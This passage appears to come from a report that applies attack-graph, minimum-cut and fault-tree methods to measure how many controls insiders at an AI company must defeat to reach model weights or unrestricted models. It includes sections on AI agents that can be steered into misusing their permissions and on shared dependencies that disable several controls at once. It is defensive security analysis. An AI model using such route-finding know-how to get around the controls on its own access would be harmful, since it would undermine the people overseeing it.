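where *E*(*k*) is 1 divided by the sum of the rates out of *k*, *P*(*k*, *i*) is the rate from *k* to *i* multiplied by *E*(*k*), and the sum covers every point *i* that the attacker could reach next. At the target, the METF is zero. If there is only one route, the formula simply adds up the average efforts: 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ and so on. If every arrow has one control and each takes one unit of effort, this is the number of controls on the route.

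With several routes, the answer depends on how the attacker behaves. Ortalo and colleagues compare three assumptions:

- **Shortest path:** the attacker takes the route with the lowest total effort.
- **Total memory:** after each success, the attacker considers every step now open to them, including ones they passed over earlier.
- **Memoryless:** the attacker considers only the steps that lead on from the point they have just reached, and never goes back.

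For example, suppose an engineer can reach an unrestricted model through account C. Getting into C takes one day on average and getting from there to the model takes another, so the METF is two days under all three assumptions. A new weakness then lets the engineer get into account D, also in one day on average. Getting from D to the model takes four days.

Under the shortest-path assumption the METF is still 2, because the route through C is still the best one.

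Under the memoryless assumption, the engineer tries for both accounts and gets into one of them after half a day on average, with an equal chance of each. They then have to go on from there, which takes one day from C or four from D. The METF is

½ + ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 days.

Under total memory, an engineer who is in one account can still try for the other. The calculation starts from the last stage and works back:

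1. In both accounts, the engineer has two ways to reach the model, with rates of 1 and ¼. The average is 1/1.25 = 0.8 days.
2. In C only, the engineer can go for the model or for D, each with a rate of 1. The average is 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9 days.
3. In D only, the engineer can go for the model with a rate of ¼ or for C with a rate of 1. The average is 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 days.
4. From the start, it is 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 1.44 = 1.67 days.

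The same new weakness leaves one figure unchanged, lowers another to 1.67 and raises the third, the memoryless figure, to 3, even though a weakness can't make the company safer. The memoryless figure rises because the imagined engineer may go into D and stay there, however long the last step takes. In this example, it rises whenever the last step through D takes longer on average than the whole route through C.

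Total memory never has this problem, because a new route always lowers the result. But it is much harder to calculate. The analyst has to consider every combination of points the attacker might have reached, and twenty accounts can give more than a million combinations.

Ortalo and colleagues reject the shortest-path assumption as unrealistic. An attacker would need to know the whole graph to choose the best route, and they argue that nobody could draw the graph without already having all the privileges in it. Their argument is less convincing for insiders at an AI company. An engineer who helped build the permission system may remember its structure, and some employees may be able to read the company's own map of it.

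An earlier paper from the same group, Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche's *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (1996), shows why it can be useful to calculate these figures separately for each role. It uses an illustrative university network and measures time instead of effort. An ordinary user has one direct way into a certain account, which takes a week on average. Including all the other routes lowers the average to about two days, mainly because of a longer route through five other points whose steps are mostly quick. PhD students can reach a professor's account about as fast as the system staff can, in 0.98 weeks on average. One of the students has an easy way into a system staff member's account, which the students' job titles would not reveal.

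### Thirteen months on a Unix network

Ortalo and colleagues tested these measures on a real network of about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations with a shared file system. From June 1995 to the end of July 1996, their software checked the file system every day for 13 common kinds of weakness, including guessable passwords, careless .rhosts files and settings files that other people could change. They built a privilege graph from each day's results, 385 in all. They then calculated how an insider with only the basic privileges of any registered user could reach two targets: "root", the account that bypasses all access controls, and the group of system administrators.

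The network contained no critical information and its users cared little about security. The researchers didn't ask anyone to fix the weaknesses, because they wanted to see how the measures responded to ordinary changes. They gave each kind of attack one of four success rates, from 0.1 for the easiest to 0.0001 for the hardest. They admitted the rates were rather arbitrary.

The table shows some of the changes they recorded. The dashes mark figures that their software couldn't calculate because there were too many routes.

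| Date | What changed | Target | Change in number of routes | Memoryless METF | Total-memory METF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Aug 1995 | One user gave nearly 600 others a means of attack | Administrators | +3,445 | +108% | – |
| 18 Oct 1995 | One user's .rhosts file became writable by everyone | Root | +2 | −8% | −27% |
| 18 Oct 1995 | The same change | Administrators | +1 | +13% | −5% |
| 25 Oct 1995 | One user's settings files became open to attack by members of their group | Root | +46 | +74% | – |
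| 3 Jan 1996 | One password became guessable | Root | +3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 21 Mar 1996 | Several direct attacks on root became possible for everyone, among other changes | Root | 0 | −98% | −98% |

The shortest route changed only three times in the 13 months, once for root and twice for the administrators. Ortalo and colleagues conclude that its length is not sensitive enough for daily monitoring, but they still found the route worth examining because it shows which weaknesses matter most. A control count also measures the shortest route, so it will probably have the same limitation. Many permissions at an AI company could become looser without changing the count for any role.

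The number of routes, by contrast, changed so often that an administrator who investigated every change would have spent much of their time on unimportant ones, like the guessable password in January. It also missed a serious change on 21 March, when the expected effort to reach root fell by 98% but the number of routes stayed the same. A list of the network's weaknesses would also have raised many alarms, because it doesn't show whether a weakness lies on a route to anything important.

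The memoryless METF rose after some changes that made the network less safe, as in the example with account D. In August it more than doubled when one user's mistake opened thousands of routes to the administrators. The total-memory figure behaved most plausibly, but for the administrators' group it couldn't be calculated for long periods, including some of the most serious ones. Ortalo and colleagues would use the memoryless figure when they can't calculate the total-memory one, and investigate any large change in it, up or down.

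Actual attacks were too rare to check the figures against, so the study shows how the measures respond to changes in permissions but not whether they predict break-ins. The journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche, 1999), covers a longer period of nearly two years. Ortalo and Deswarte also applied the method to a bank agency.

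### BloodHound

The best-known modern tool of this kind is BloodHound, from the security company SpecterOps. It began with Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage their accounts, groups and computers, and it builds its graph from the permissions recorded there. Most of its arrows mean much the same as Dacier and Deswarte's. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* calls an arrow "traversable" if whoever controls its starting point can take enough control of its end point to use the arrows that lead from there. For example, a service desk may have permission to reset Bob's password without knowing the old one. Anyone on the service desk could reset it, log in as Bob and use his privileges. This arrow too represents a useful feature, since people forget their passwords.

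The definition matters because arrows have to form paths. A user may belong to a group that has full control of the directory, and the graph is useful because it connects the user to the directory through the group. According to SpecterOps' *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025), many people who propose additions to BloodHound overlook this and suggest points and arrows that never form a path of more than one step. A company that maps its model-serving software could make the same mistake. An arrow from "serving engineer" to "filter settings" is of little use unless another arrow connects the filter settings to unrestricted use.

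SpecterOps also defines exposure, a measure of the extent to which accounts in a directory have direct or indirect routes to its most critical assets. An AI company could treat its weights and helpful-only models as critical assets and count the accounts that have any route to them. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people have access, and this count would be a useful addition because it includes people who could get access.

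BloodHound now maps systems well beyond Microsoft's directories. In 2025, version 8.0 introduced OpenGraph, which lets users add their own kinds of points and arrows. Adding these had previously taken SpecterOps considerable programming work. *BloodHound 9.0* (Kohler, 2026) announced that the paid version could now automatically find and rank routes through three other services: Okta, which handles logins, Jamf, which manages Apple devices, and GitHub, which stores code. In July 2026, SpecterOps added Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft's system for managing the identities of AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026). The graph can now include a route that begins with a login service, passes through a code repository and ends in cloud storage. An AI company needs something close to this, because different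 teams may run those services and each may know only its own part.

Many companies that use GitHub require a second person to review a change before it can join the main version of their code. SpecterOps' *GH_CanWriteBranch* describes an arrow meaning that a person or role can write to a particular branch, or version, of the code. BloodHound uses the rules on reviews and on who may submit changes directly to determine whether to draw this arrow. It also records the reason, such as that the branch has no protection or that the person may bypass it. BloodHound correctly ignores a review rule for people who are exempt from it, but when the rule applies, it draws no arrow, as if the step were impossible. To count controls, a company would need to draw the arrow anyway and label it "one reviewer's approval", since a careless or dishonest reviewer might approve the change.

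Evidence on whether these tools prevent attacks is thin. ChannelLife's *Identity attack path management gains ground, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 security decision-makers, carried out by the research firm Omdia for SpecterOps, which sells such tools. In the survey, 35% said their organisation had fully implemented a tool for managing such routes, up from 21% in 2025. SpecterOps (2026) adds that 41% had difficulty deciding which routes to deal with first. The survey measured what organisations had bought and how they felt about it. Still, the difficulty is similar to the one at LAAS thirty years earlier, in that software finds more routes than people have time to examine.

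### Service accounts and AI agents

Many points in a modern graph represent software and systems rather than people. A service account, for example, is an account that a program uses for tasks such as copying a model's weights to the computers that run it. It may have more access than any employee, though people rarely think of it as an insider. SpecterOps (2026) lists service accounts, AI agents, code repositories and the systems that automatically test and release code among what BloodHound can map.

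A service account needs outgoing arrows to everything it can do and incoming arrows from everyone who can use its password or key, change the program it runs, or change its permissions. For example, a junior engineer at an AI company may have no direct access to the weights but be able to edit a release script run by an account that does. The engineer then has a route to the weights, and the controls on that route are whatever reviews apply to the script.

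AI agents that act with a user's permissions work in the same way, except that people can also direct them in ordinary language. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* describes an extension that maps how Microsoft agents connect to the identities, users, credentials and automated workflows around them. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026), which says the extension is still in preview, gives two examples of how such agents create routes. An agent that anyone can talk to may have access that normally requires a login, so a stranger may be able to use that access through it. Companies can also create many agents from one template, called a blueprint, and someone who gains control of the blueprint may obtain the access of every agent made from it.

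SpecterOps points out that these routes come from combinations of settings that are each valid on their own and are often managed by different teams. This is the same problem as with U1, U2 and U3, except that the route now passes through an agent. For example, an administrator might reasonably let an agent use their permissions to handle routine requests, and another team might reasonably let all researchers send it requests. Every researcher then has a possible route to the administrator's access.

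How much of that access the researcher gets depends on their power over the agent. Someone who can copy the agent's credentials can do everything it is permitted to do. Someone who can only send it requests gets only what the agent will do for them, so its instructions and refusals act as a control. An analyst should draw these two cases as separate arrows, and shouldn't count the refusals as a control against anyone who can rewrite the agent's instructions or replace its model with a helpful-only one.

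## Counting controls with shortest routes and minimum cuts

A company with a privilege graph can calculate two numbers for each role. The length of the shortest route to unrestricted use is the fewest controls an insider in that role must defeat. The minimum cut is the smallest set of arrows whose removal closes every route, so its size is the fewest permissions the company must take away to shut the role out. People often confuse the two numbers, but a company wants the number of controls to be large and the number of permissions to be small.

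The simplest case has one control on every arrow, and no control that guards two arrows.

### A map with five arrows

Suppose a researcher, R, can join either the on-call group, A, which deals with outages, or the evaluation team, B. Members of both can get into C, a console that controls the filters and logs for a test copy of the model. From C, a person can reach T, unrestricted use. The arrows are

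R → A, R → B, A → C, B → C, C → T,

and each has its own approval.

The researcher has two routes, one through A and one through B. Each has three approvals, so the shortest route has length three. But both routes end with the arrow from C to T, so the company can block them by closing that arrow alone, and the minimum cut is one.

A minimum cut of one is good news for the company, because a stronger check in one place would affect every route. It does not mean that a single approval protects the model. If the approval between C and T failed, the researcher would still have to get past two others.

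### Two meanings of "cut"

Fault-tree analysts use a similar term, "cut set", for something quite different. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, describes cut sets as combinations of basic events that make the event at the top of the tree happen. If that event is unrestricted use, the minimal cut sets of the small map are {R → A, A → C, C → T} and {R → B, B → C, C → T}. These are the insider's routes, which earlier sections called minimal attack sets.

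Fault-tree analysts also have a term for the defender's side. A path set is a collection of events that prevents the top event as long as none of them happens. The two fields therefore use "cut" and "path" almost the opposite way round:

| What the set does | In a graph | In a fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal if the attacker completes every step | Path or route | Cut set |
| Stops every attack if the defender blocks every step | Cut | Path set |

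"Cut" means different things in nuclear safety and network engineering. When a nuclear safety consultant tells an AI company that its smallest cut set has three members, they mean that an insider has to complete three steps to get unrestricted model use. A network engineer who says this about the smallest cut means that the company has to close three arrows to block every route to that access.

### What a layer of defence is

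Companies often describe their security as having several layers, without defining a layer. A theorem that Robacker published in 1956 gives the word an exact meaning. As Schrijver (2017), in *A Course in Combinatorial Optimization*, states it, the length of the shortest route equals the largest number of cuts that share no arrow. If each of these cuts is a layer, the small map has three:

1. R → A and R → B
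2. A → C and B → C
3. C → T

There can't be more layers than steps on the shortest route. Every route has to cross every layer, and it needs a different arrow for each because no two layers share an arrow.

Sorting the points by their distance from R shows why there are always as many layers as steps. R is at distance 0, A and B are at 1, C is at 2 and T is at 3. The first layer consists of the arrows from distance 0 to distance 1, the second of those from 1 to 2, and so on. No arrow can skip a layer, because a point one step from a point at distance 1 is at distance 2 at most. Every route from R to T therefore has to use an arrow from every layer, and no arrow is in two layers. A computer can sort the points in time proportional to the number of arrows.

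Outsiders can use this to test a company's claims. A company that claims five layers should be able to list five sets of arrows that don't overlap, where every route includes at least one arrow from each set. Five kinds of control, such as refusals, filters, logs, approvals and background checks, may amount to far fewer layers if some apply only on certain routes.

In practice, an arrow may have several controls or none. The analyst then uses the number of controls on each arrow as its length and finds the route with the smallest total, which standard methods do quickly. Schrijver gives a corresponding version of the theorem, in which an arrow can belong to at most as many layers as it has controls, so an arrow with two approvals can belong to two layers and an arrow with no controls can't belong to any.

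### Adding an emergency override

Now suppose the company gives the on-call group an emergency override to fix outages faster. The override adds an arrow directly from A to T, guarded by one approval like every other arrow.

The researcher can now go from R to A to T with only two approvals. The company has six approvals instead of five, and the original five work as well as before, but the control count has dropped from three to two. The arrow from C to T no longer forms a layer by itself because the override bypasses it. The first remaining layer consists of R → A and R → B, and the second consists of A → C, B → C and A → T.

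The minimum cut has risen from one to two, because closing either C → T or the override leaves the other open. The minimum cut always has as many arrows as the largest number of routes that share no arrow (Menger's theorem, 1927). The routes R → A → T and R → B → C → T share no arrow, so the company must close at least one on each, and no single arrow is enough.

| | Without the override | With the override |
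|---|---|---|
| Arrows, each with one approval | 5 | 6 |
| Shortest route, and number of layers | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum cut, and number of routes that share no arrow | 1 | 2 |

Both changes make the company less safe, although one number fell and the other rose. Anyone who mistook the minimum cut for the number of controls the insider must get past would conclude that the override had doubled the protection.

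Adding a second, separate approval to the override would bring the count back to three. The override could then belong to two layers, one with A → C and B → C and the other with C → T. The minimum cut would still be two, since the company would still have to close two arrows to shut the researcher out.

Menger's theorem is also useful in arguments about how many permissions a company has to remove. An engineer can prove that at least four have to go by showing four routes with no arrow in common, and that four are enough by naming four whose removal blocks every route.

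The two numbers also limit each other. Fulkerson (1967), in *Networks, Frames, Blocking Systems*, describes a result by Moore and Shannon:

shortest route × minimum cut ≤ number of arrows.

With the override, this is 2 × 2 = 4, which is less than 6. The product can never exceed the number of arrows, because every layer is a cut, so it has at least as many arrows as the minimum cut, and the layers don't overlap. If a map has 60 arrows with one control each and the insider must defeat at least four controls, the company can shut the insider out by closing 15 arrows or fewer. For a map of the same size, the more controls the insider must defeat, the lower this limit is.

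### When some arrows cost more to close

Counting arrows treats every permission as equally easy to remove, but taking researchers out of the on-call group might slow down repairs, while removing an old permission might inconvenience nobody. The max-flow min-cut theorem, from Ford and Fulkerson's *Maximal Flow Through a Network* (1956), allows for such differences by giving each arrow a limited capacity, like a pipe. It states that the largest flow from R to T equals the smallest total capacity of any cut between them. If every capacity is one, this leads to Menger's theorem. *On the Max Flow Min Cut Theorem of Networks* (Dantzig and Fulkerson, 1955) shows that both theorems are applications of the duality theorem for linear inequalities.

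A company can use the cost of closing each arrow as its capacity. Suppose these are the costs, in hours of lost work a week:

| Arrow | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|
| R → A | 6 |
| R → B | 5 |
| A → C | 2 |
| B → C | 2 |
| C → T | 6 |
| A → T (override) | 3 |

The cheapest cut can be found by sending flow through the pipes:

1. Send 3 units along R → A → T, which fills the override.
2. Send 2 units along R → A → C → T, which fills A → C.
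3. Send 2 units along R → B → C → T, which fills B → C.

The total is 7. The pipes from R to A and from R to B still have room, but every pipe leading out of A or B is full, so no more can get through. Those full pipes, A → C, B → C and A → T, form the minimum cut, and closing them takes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 hours. The company could shut the researcher out by closing only two, but the quickest pair to close, R → A and B → C, would take 8 hours.

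On larger maps, the search for more room must also check whether reducing a flow sent earlier would let more through in total. Software does this routinely.

The company can't remove some arrows, because somebody has to be able to repair the system. The analyst gives these arrows infinite weight. If the minimum cut then has infinite weight, some route consists entirely of permissions that people need, and the company can protect it only by adding controls.

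### Steps that need two things at once

These methods assume that a person who holds one point can use any arrow leading from it. This fails for encrypted weights, which an insider can read only with both the file and the key. Suppose one approval guards each. An ordinary graph would have one arrow to the goal from the file and another from the key, as if either were enough, so its shortest route would be one approval and its minimum cut would be two arrows. In reality the insider must get past two approvals, and the company can stop the attack by denying either the file or the key, so the graph understates the shortest route and overstates the minimum cut.

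Drawing the requirement correctly fixes this example, but the relation between routes and layers can still fail in others. Suppose the company splits the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to decrypt the weights, and puts one control on each part. An insider must defeat two controls. To stop every attack, the company must deny two of the three parts, because any two that remained would be enough. But any two pairs chosen from three parts overlap, so the company has only one layer. Moore and Shannon's inequality fails too, because the number of controls an insider must defeat times the number of parts the company must deny is 2 × 2, which is more than the three controls in total. Fulkerson notes that outside ordinary networks such results hold only under certain conditions.

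One result that Fulkerson describes, about the difficulty of the controls, does hold for all such systems. Suppose the controls on the three parts have difficulties of 1, 3 and 5. The insider would choose the parts rated 1 and 3, and the harder of these is 3. The company would do best to rely on the controls rated 3 and 5, and the weaker of these is also 3. The hardest control on the insider's easiest attack is always as difficult as the weakest control in the company's best blocking set. A company can therefore work out what level of skill would defeat it even when it can't divide its defences into layers.

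### The smallest set of steps to block

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) represents steps with several requirements by making each point in the graph stand for the state of the whole network, including everything the attacker has obtained so far. A step is then possible only from states that meet all its requirements. The paper uses a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a system, to find every state from which an attacker could still reach the goal.

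The maps become very large. Their first example has two target computers and four kinds of attack. After they added two more computers and four more kinds of attack, the map had 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows.

The same step also appears in many places, because an attacker might take it before or after various other steps. At an AI company, getting into one administrator's account might appear as hundreds of arrows. An ordinary minimum cut would count each arrow separately, although one change to the account might remove them all. The company needs to know the smallest number of steps to block. Jha and colleagues show that finding this number is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every such problem.

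They also show that it is equivalent to the well-known hitting set problem. Each successful attack is a set of steps, and the defender wants the smallest collection of steps that includes at least one from every set. As with attack trees, the full list of attacks may be too long to write out.

Their method is to block the step that appears in the most attacks, remove those attacks, and repeat until none are left. This is usually sensible but can miss the best answer. For example, suppose there are six attacks:

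- Blocking step *x* stops attacks 1, 2 and 3.
- Blocking step *y* stops attacks 4, 5 and 6.
- Blocking step *z* stops attacks 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The method first blocks *z*, because that stops four attacks. It then has to block both *x* and *y* to stop attacks 1 and 6, so it blocks three steps in total, although blocking only *x* and *y* would have stopped every attack.

Jha and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can exceed the minimum. If no step appears in more than *d* attacks, the method never blocks more than

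1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*

times as many steps as necessary. For *d* = 100 this is about 5.2. The guarantee is loose, but it grows slowly. The method is also fast only if the analyst can quickly count the attacks that include each step. Jha and colleagues can do this when the graph has no loops and no attack uses the same step twice.

A company can't always block a step directly. It may instead have a list of measures, such as a software update or a new approval, that each block several steps. Choosing the fewest measures that block the chosen steps is another hitting set problem. Checking a proposed plan is much easier. An overseer can delete every arrow the plan would remove and see whether the goal is still reachable. This verifies whether the company's planned changes would close every route on its map, even if nobody knows whether a plan with fewer measures exists.

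### Vital areas in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers were solving this kind of problem in practice decades before anyone applied it to computer networks. A saboteur might release radioactive material by damaging various combinations of equipment, so the operator has to decide which parts of the plant to protect. *Fault tree analysis for vital area identification*, a conference paper from Sandia Laboratories, describes an analysis that first identifies the acts of sabotage that could lead to a release, then the areas where someone could carry them out, and finally the areas that the operator must protect to prevent a release.

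The last stage works by turning the tree upside down logically. Suppose a release requires sabotage in area 1 and also in either area 2 or area 3:

release = 1 AND (2 OR 3).

The opposite of this statement describes how to prevent a release. Each AND becomes an OR, each OR becomes an AND, and "sabotage in the area" becomes "no sabotage in the area":

no release = NOT 1 OR (NOT 2 AND NOT 3).

The operator can therefore protect area 1 alone, or areas 2 and 3 together. Either choice includes at least one area from every combination a saboteur could use. *A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities* (2005) follows this procedure and starts from the facility's safety analyses, so analysts don't have to work out from scratch how its equipment could fail. The smallest set isn't always the best choice, because protecting an area can affect safety, cost and everyday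 work.

*Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Varnado and Haarman, 1980) reports that analysts had studied about 30 American plants by 1980. The method was still in use 28 years later, when *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008) set out a process for finding the minimum set of areas to protect in order to prevent every sabotage scenario. Guidance from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, also covers how to identify vital areas.

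The same calculation works for the earlier tree with the filter and the log. That tree's minimal attack sets were {*a*} (the platform account) and {*b*, *c*} (the filter and logging accounts), so the company can protect either *a* and *b* or *a* and *c*.

Protecting one step in every attack gives a company a single layer. This may be enough at a plant if the guards keep saboteurs out of the vital areas, but it doesn't help against an employee who is allowed inside. If an AI company wants every insider to face at least three controls, every attack set must include at least three that the insider can't already pass.

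### When one discovery makes another step easier

In all these calculations, the difficulty of a step stays the same throughout an attack. But insiders may be able to make a later step easier by first collecting something elsewhere, such as a password or group membership. Chinchani, Iyer and colleagues (2005), in *Towards A Theory Of Insider Threat Assessment*, built a map for this, called a key challenge graph. Its points are computers and people, and each holds a key, meaning any useful information or ability. Each arrow between points has two difficulty ratings, a high one for someone without the right key and a low one for someone who has it.

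The insider can use an arrow from any point they have already reached. Each new point has the weight of the lowest-weight arrow leading to it from those points, given the keys collected so far. The weight of an attack is the sum of the weights of all its points.

Suppose an ordinary researcher must pass three controls to use a helpful-only model, but people on a list of approved testers face only one. A single approval gets a researcher onto the list. Being on the list doesn't give access to anything by itself, so an ordinary map would show it as a dead end and give the shortest route as three controls. The true count is two, the approval to join the list plus the one control that approved testers face.

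In an example from Chinchani and colleagues, a bank teller wants to get into the database of business accounts, which a manager handles. The teller knows that the manager is slow to install security updates. In the most likely attack, the teller exploits one weakness in the manager's computer to obtain the manager's credentials, exchanges them for a temporary key at a server, and uses the key to get into the database. Chinchani and colleagues point out that attacks like this generally don't form a path through the graph, because the insider may make a detour to collect a key and then continue from somewhere else.

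Chinchani and colleagues find such detours by building the map backwards. The analyst starts with the targets, lists the people and computers that can reach them, and notes what key each connection requires. Every place that holds one of these keys then becomes a target too, and the analyst repeats the process until nothing new turns up. At an AI company, this would put the list of approved testers on the map once somebody noticed that membership removed two controls. The costs are partly a matter of opinion, and Chinchani and colleagues accept that two analysts may choose different ones.

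Chinchani and colleagues show that finding the easiest attack on such a map is NP-hard, and that fast methods are unlikely to guarantee even a roughly correct answer on every map. The problem therefore has no equivalent of the slowly growing limit on error that Jha and colleagues proved for blocking steps. Chinchani and colleagues' fast method starts with the easiest direct path and repeatedly adds the detour that most reduces the total difficulty.

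The fast method was tested on 1,000 random maps with 15 points each, small enough for a computer to try every possible attack. It did well when the attack involved three or four points. When the attack involved 10 to 15, its answers were further above the true minimum, probably because early mistakes led to later ones. Overestimating the minimum makes a company look better protected than it is, as double counting does on an attack tree. Trying every attack was already very slow at 13 to 15 points, while the fast method took 15 to 20 minutes on maps with 200 to 300 points.

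### Closing routes in a large organisation

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) of Microsoft describe a system that searches a whole organisation for permissions to remove. They were concerned about what they call identity snowball attacks. An attacker who controls one computer can use the privileges of anyone logged in to it. Some of those people may administer other computers, where more people are logged in, and so on.

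One study covered a large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. Its graph had 351,919 points (computers, accounts and groups) and about 4.5 million arrows for logins, administrator rights and group memberships. Of 1,000 computers chosen at random from those that people had logged in to, 981 were ones from which an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others.

An ordinary minimum cut needs a start and a target, but here every computer could be either. Finding the smallest cut between two particular computers might do no more than isolate one of them. Heat-ray instead looks for a sparse cut, a small set of arrows whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. More exactly, it tries to make this ratio small:

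total cost of the arrows removed ÷ number of pairs of computers separated.

Finding the best sparse cut is NP-hard, so Heat-ray approximates it. It samples up to 1,000 starting points, finds the shortest routes to and from each, and counts how many of them use each arrow. Arrows on many routes are good candidates for removal. The calculation takes just under a minute.

Some of those arrows are permissions that people need for their work. To learn which ones, Heat-ray proposes arrows to remove, in rounds of 900, and an administrator accepts or rejects the proposals. Heat-ray then uses 12 simple features, such as how many accounts and groups connect to each end of an arrow, to estimate how much removing each of the other arrows would disrupt work, and makes new proposals.

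The number of sampled computers from which an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten, a total drop of 96%. The ten rounds took less than three hours, most of it spent reading the proposals.

The largest early improvement came from changes to groups with thousands of members that had administrator rights on some computers. Later changes mainly stopped powerful accounts from logging in to computers where they didn't need to.

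Dunagan and colleagues also tried simpler rules with the same number of proposals. One ranked groups by the number of members multiplied by the number of computers they administered. Another ranked accounts by the number of computers they logged in to multiplied by the number they administered.

| Changes | Sampled computers, out of 1,000, that could still reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
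| None | 981 |
| Restrict where powerful accounts log in | Over 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from large groups | Over 503 |
| Both of these rules | Over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The rule for large groups removed the rights of 167 groups, more than the 160 that Heat-ray found, but still left over ten times as many dangerous starting points as Heat-ray did. Dunagan and colleagues conclude that it is better to consider how a permission fits into the whole network than how powerful it looks by itself. The learning also helped, though less evenly. Without it, there were on average 2.6% more dangerous starting points in the first two rounds and 21.4% more in the next six.

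The evidence comes from one organisation, and the 96% fall was calculated on the map, not observed in actual break-ins. Dunagan and colleagues also judged the proposals themselves, using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators, and still accepted only 1,745 of the 9,000. A cut that looks easy on a map may be unacceptable to the people who depend on the permissions, so a company should consult them before relying on the result.

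An AI company has specific targets to protect, such as its weights and helpful-only models, so an ordinary minimum cut suits it better than a sparse one. Heat-ray's measure could also miss the most important routes, because it is designed to find starting points that lead to many computers. An engineer who had a short route to the weights but to nothing else would hardly affect it.

Dunagan and colleagues doubted that the last 41 starting points could all be eliminated, because people with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere. An AI company will have similar routes through its infrastructure administrators, and will have to add controls to those routes instead of closing them.

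## When several controls fail together

Adding a control to a route helps only if the insider then needs something new to get past it. Suppose a researcher has to pass four checkpoints to reach unrestricted use: an approval, a filter, a log that someone reads and a second-person review. If all four use the same login system to identify people, anyone who controls that system can get past them all by acting as someone they let through, even though the map shows four controls.

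This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness disables several controls at once. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines when it flew through volcanic ash. The engines were separate machines, but they took in the same air. At an AI company, several controls may depend on the same:

- login system
- code, such as a library that two filters both use
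- administrator, who can change all of them
- configuration setting, like the one that disabled both a filter and a log at Anthropic
- supplier, whose faulty update reaches every product the company buys from it

### Labelling controls with what they depend on

To find such weaknesses on a map, the analyst labels each control with the things it depends on. If every control depends on just one thing, the control count for a route is the number of distinct labels on it. But most controls depend on several things, and losing any of them is enough to disable the control. The four checkpoints might have these labels:

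| Control | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Approval | Login system, approval software |
| Filter | Login system, serving configuration (the settings of the software that delivers the model) |
| Log | Login system, serving configuration |
| Second-person review | Login system, code repository |

The count is the size of the smallest set of labels that includes at least one from every row of the table. The table has four different labels, but the count is one because the login system is in every row. If the company gives the second-person review its own login system, the count rises to two. If none of the controls relied on a login system, the count would be three, because the filter and the log would still share the serving configuration.

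Finding this set for one route is the hitting set problem from the previous section, and it is manageable for a handful of controls. Comparing routes is harder. Suppose a researcher can get into a test console either with a manager's approval or by passing two checks, one that depends on the login system and one that depends on the serving configuration. Getting from the console to the unrestricted model takes two more checks, which depend on the same login system and the same configuration. A researcher who starts with the manager has to defeat three things, while one who starts with the two checks has to defeat only two. A standard shortest-route method keeps only the best way to each point, so it would keep the manager's approval, discard the two checks and return three instead of two.

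No known method quickly finds the route with the fewest distinct labels on every map, because an analyst can turn any hitting set problem into such a map. The analyst draws a row of points with one gap for each set, and fills each gap with one arrow for every member of that set, labelled with that member. The fewest labels needed to cross the row are then the smallest hitting set. Closing every route by removing the fewest labels is just as hard, as Jha and colleagues showed for blocking the fewest steps.

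Telecom engineers deal with the same problem. Two cables that look separate on a network map may lie in the same trench, where one digger can cut both. Engineers call such cables a shared-risk link group and try to choose a backup route that shares no group with the main one.

### Counting unknown weaknesses

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, apply this kind of counting to software flaws that defenders don't yet know about, which security engineers call zero-day vulnerabilities. Nobody can say how likely such flaws are, so they count how many different ones an attacker would need:

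*k* = min (number of distinct unknown flaws used in *q*), taken over every attack *q* that reaches the target.

If an attack uses the same flaw twice, the flaw counts once. A step that only gives the attacker wider privileges on a computer they have already broken into adds nothing to the count, unless the program they broke into is isolated from the rest of the computer.

In their example, an outsider wants full control of computer 2, which is behind a firewall. The outsider can connect to computer 1, which runs a web server and SSH, a program for logging in remotely. Computer 2 also runs SSH. The outsider could use two flaws, the first in either the web server or the firewall and the second in SSH. But a single flaw in SSH would let them into computer 1 and from there into computer 2, so *k* is one. If the administrator restricts which machines may connect to SSH on computer 1, the outsider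 needs another flaw to get around the restriction, and *k* rises to two. A scanner that looks for known flaws would rate both arrangements as equally secure.

Making the software more varied doesn't always raise *k*. Wang and colleagues describe a network with three web servers that all run the same program. Giving each server a different program leaves *k* unchanged, because the attacker needs to get through only one server. For the same reason, an AI company that replaces one of two identical filters with a different product gains little unless the insider has to get past both. In another of their examples, *k* starts at two, and adding a backup copy of an important server can leave it at two, lower it to one or raise it to three, depending on where in the network the backup goes.

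Wang and colleagues prove that finding *k* is NP-hard. Their proof uses steps that require several things at once, so the problem is hard even if no flaw repeats. Checking whether *k* reaches a small fixed number is much easier, and so is the equivalent check for labels. To check that no two failures open a route, a company can take every pair of labels, delete the controls that the pair would disable, and see whether the insider can reach the goal. With 50 labels, this takes 1,225 checks. The method still depends on having the whole map. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original method assumes a complete attack graph.

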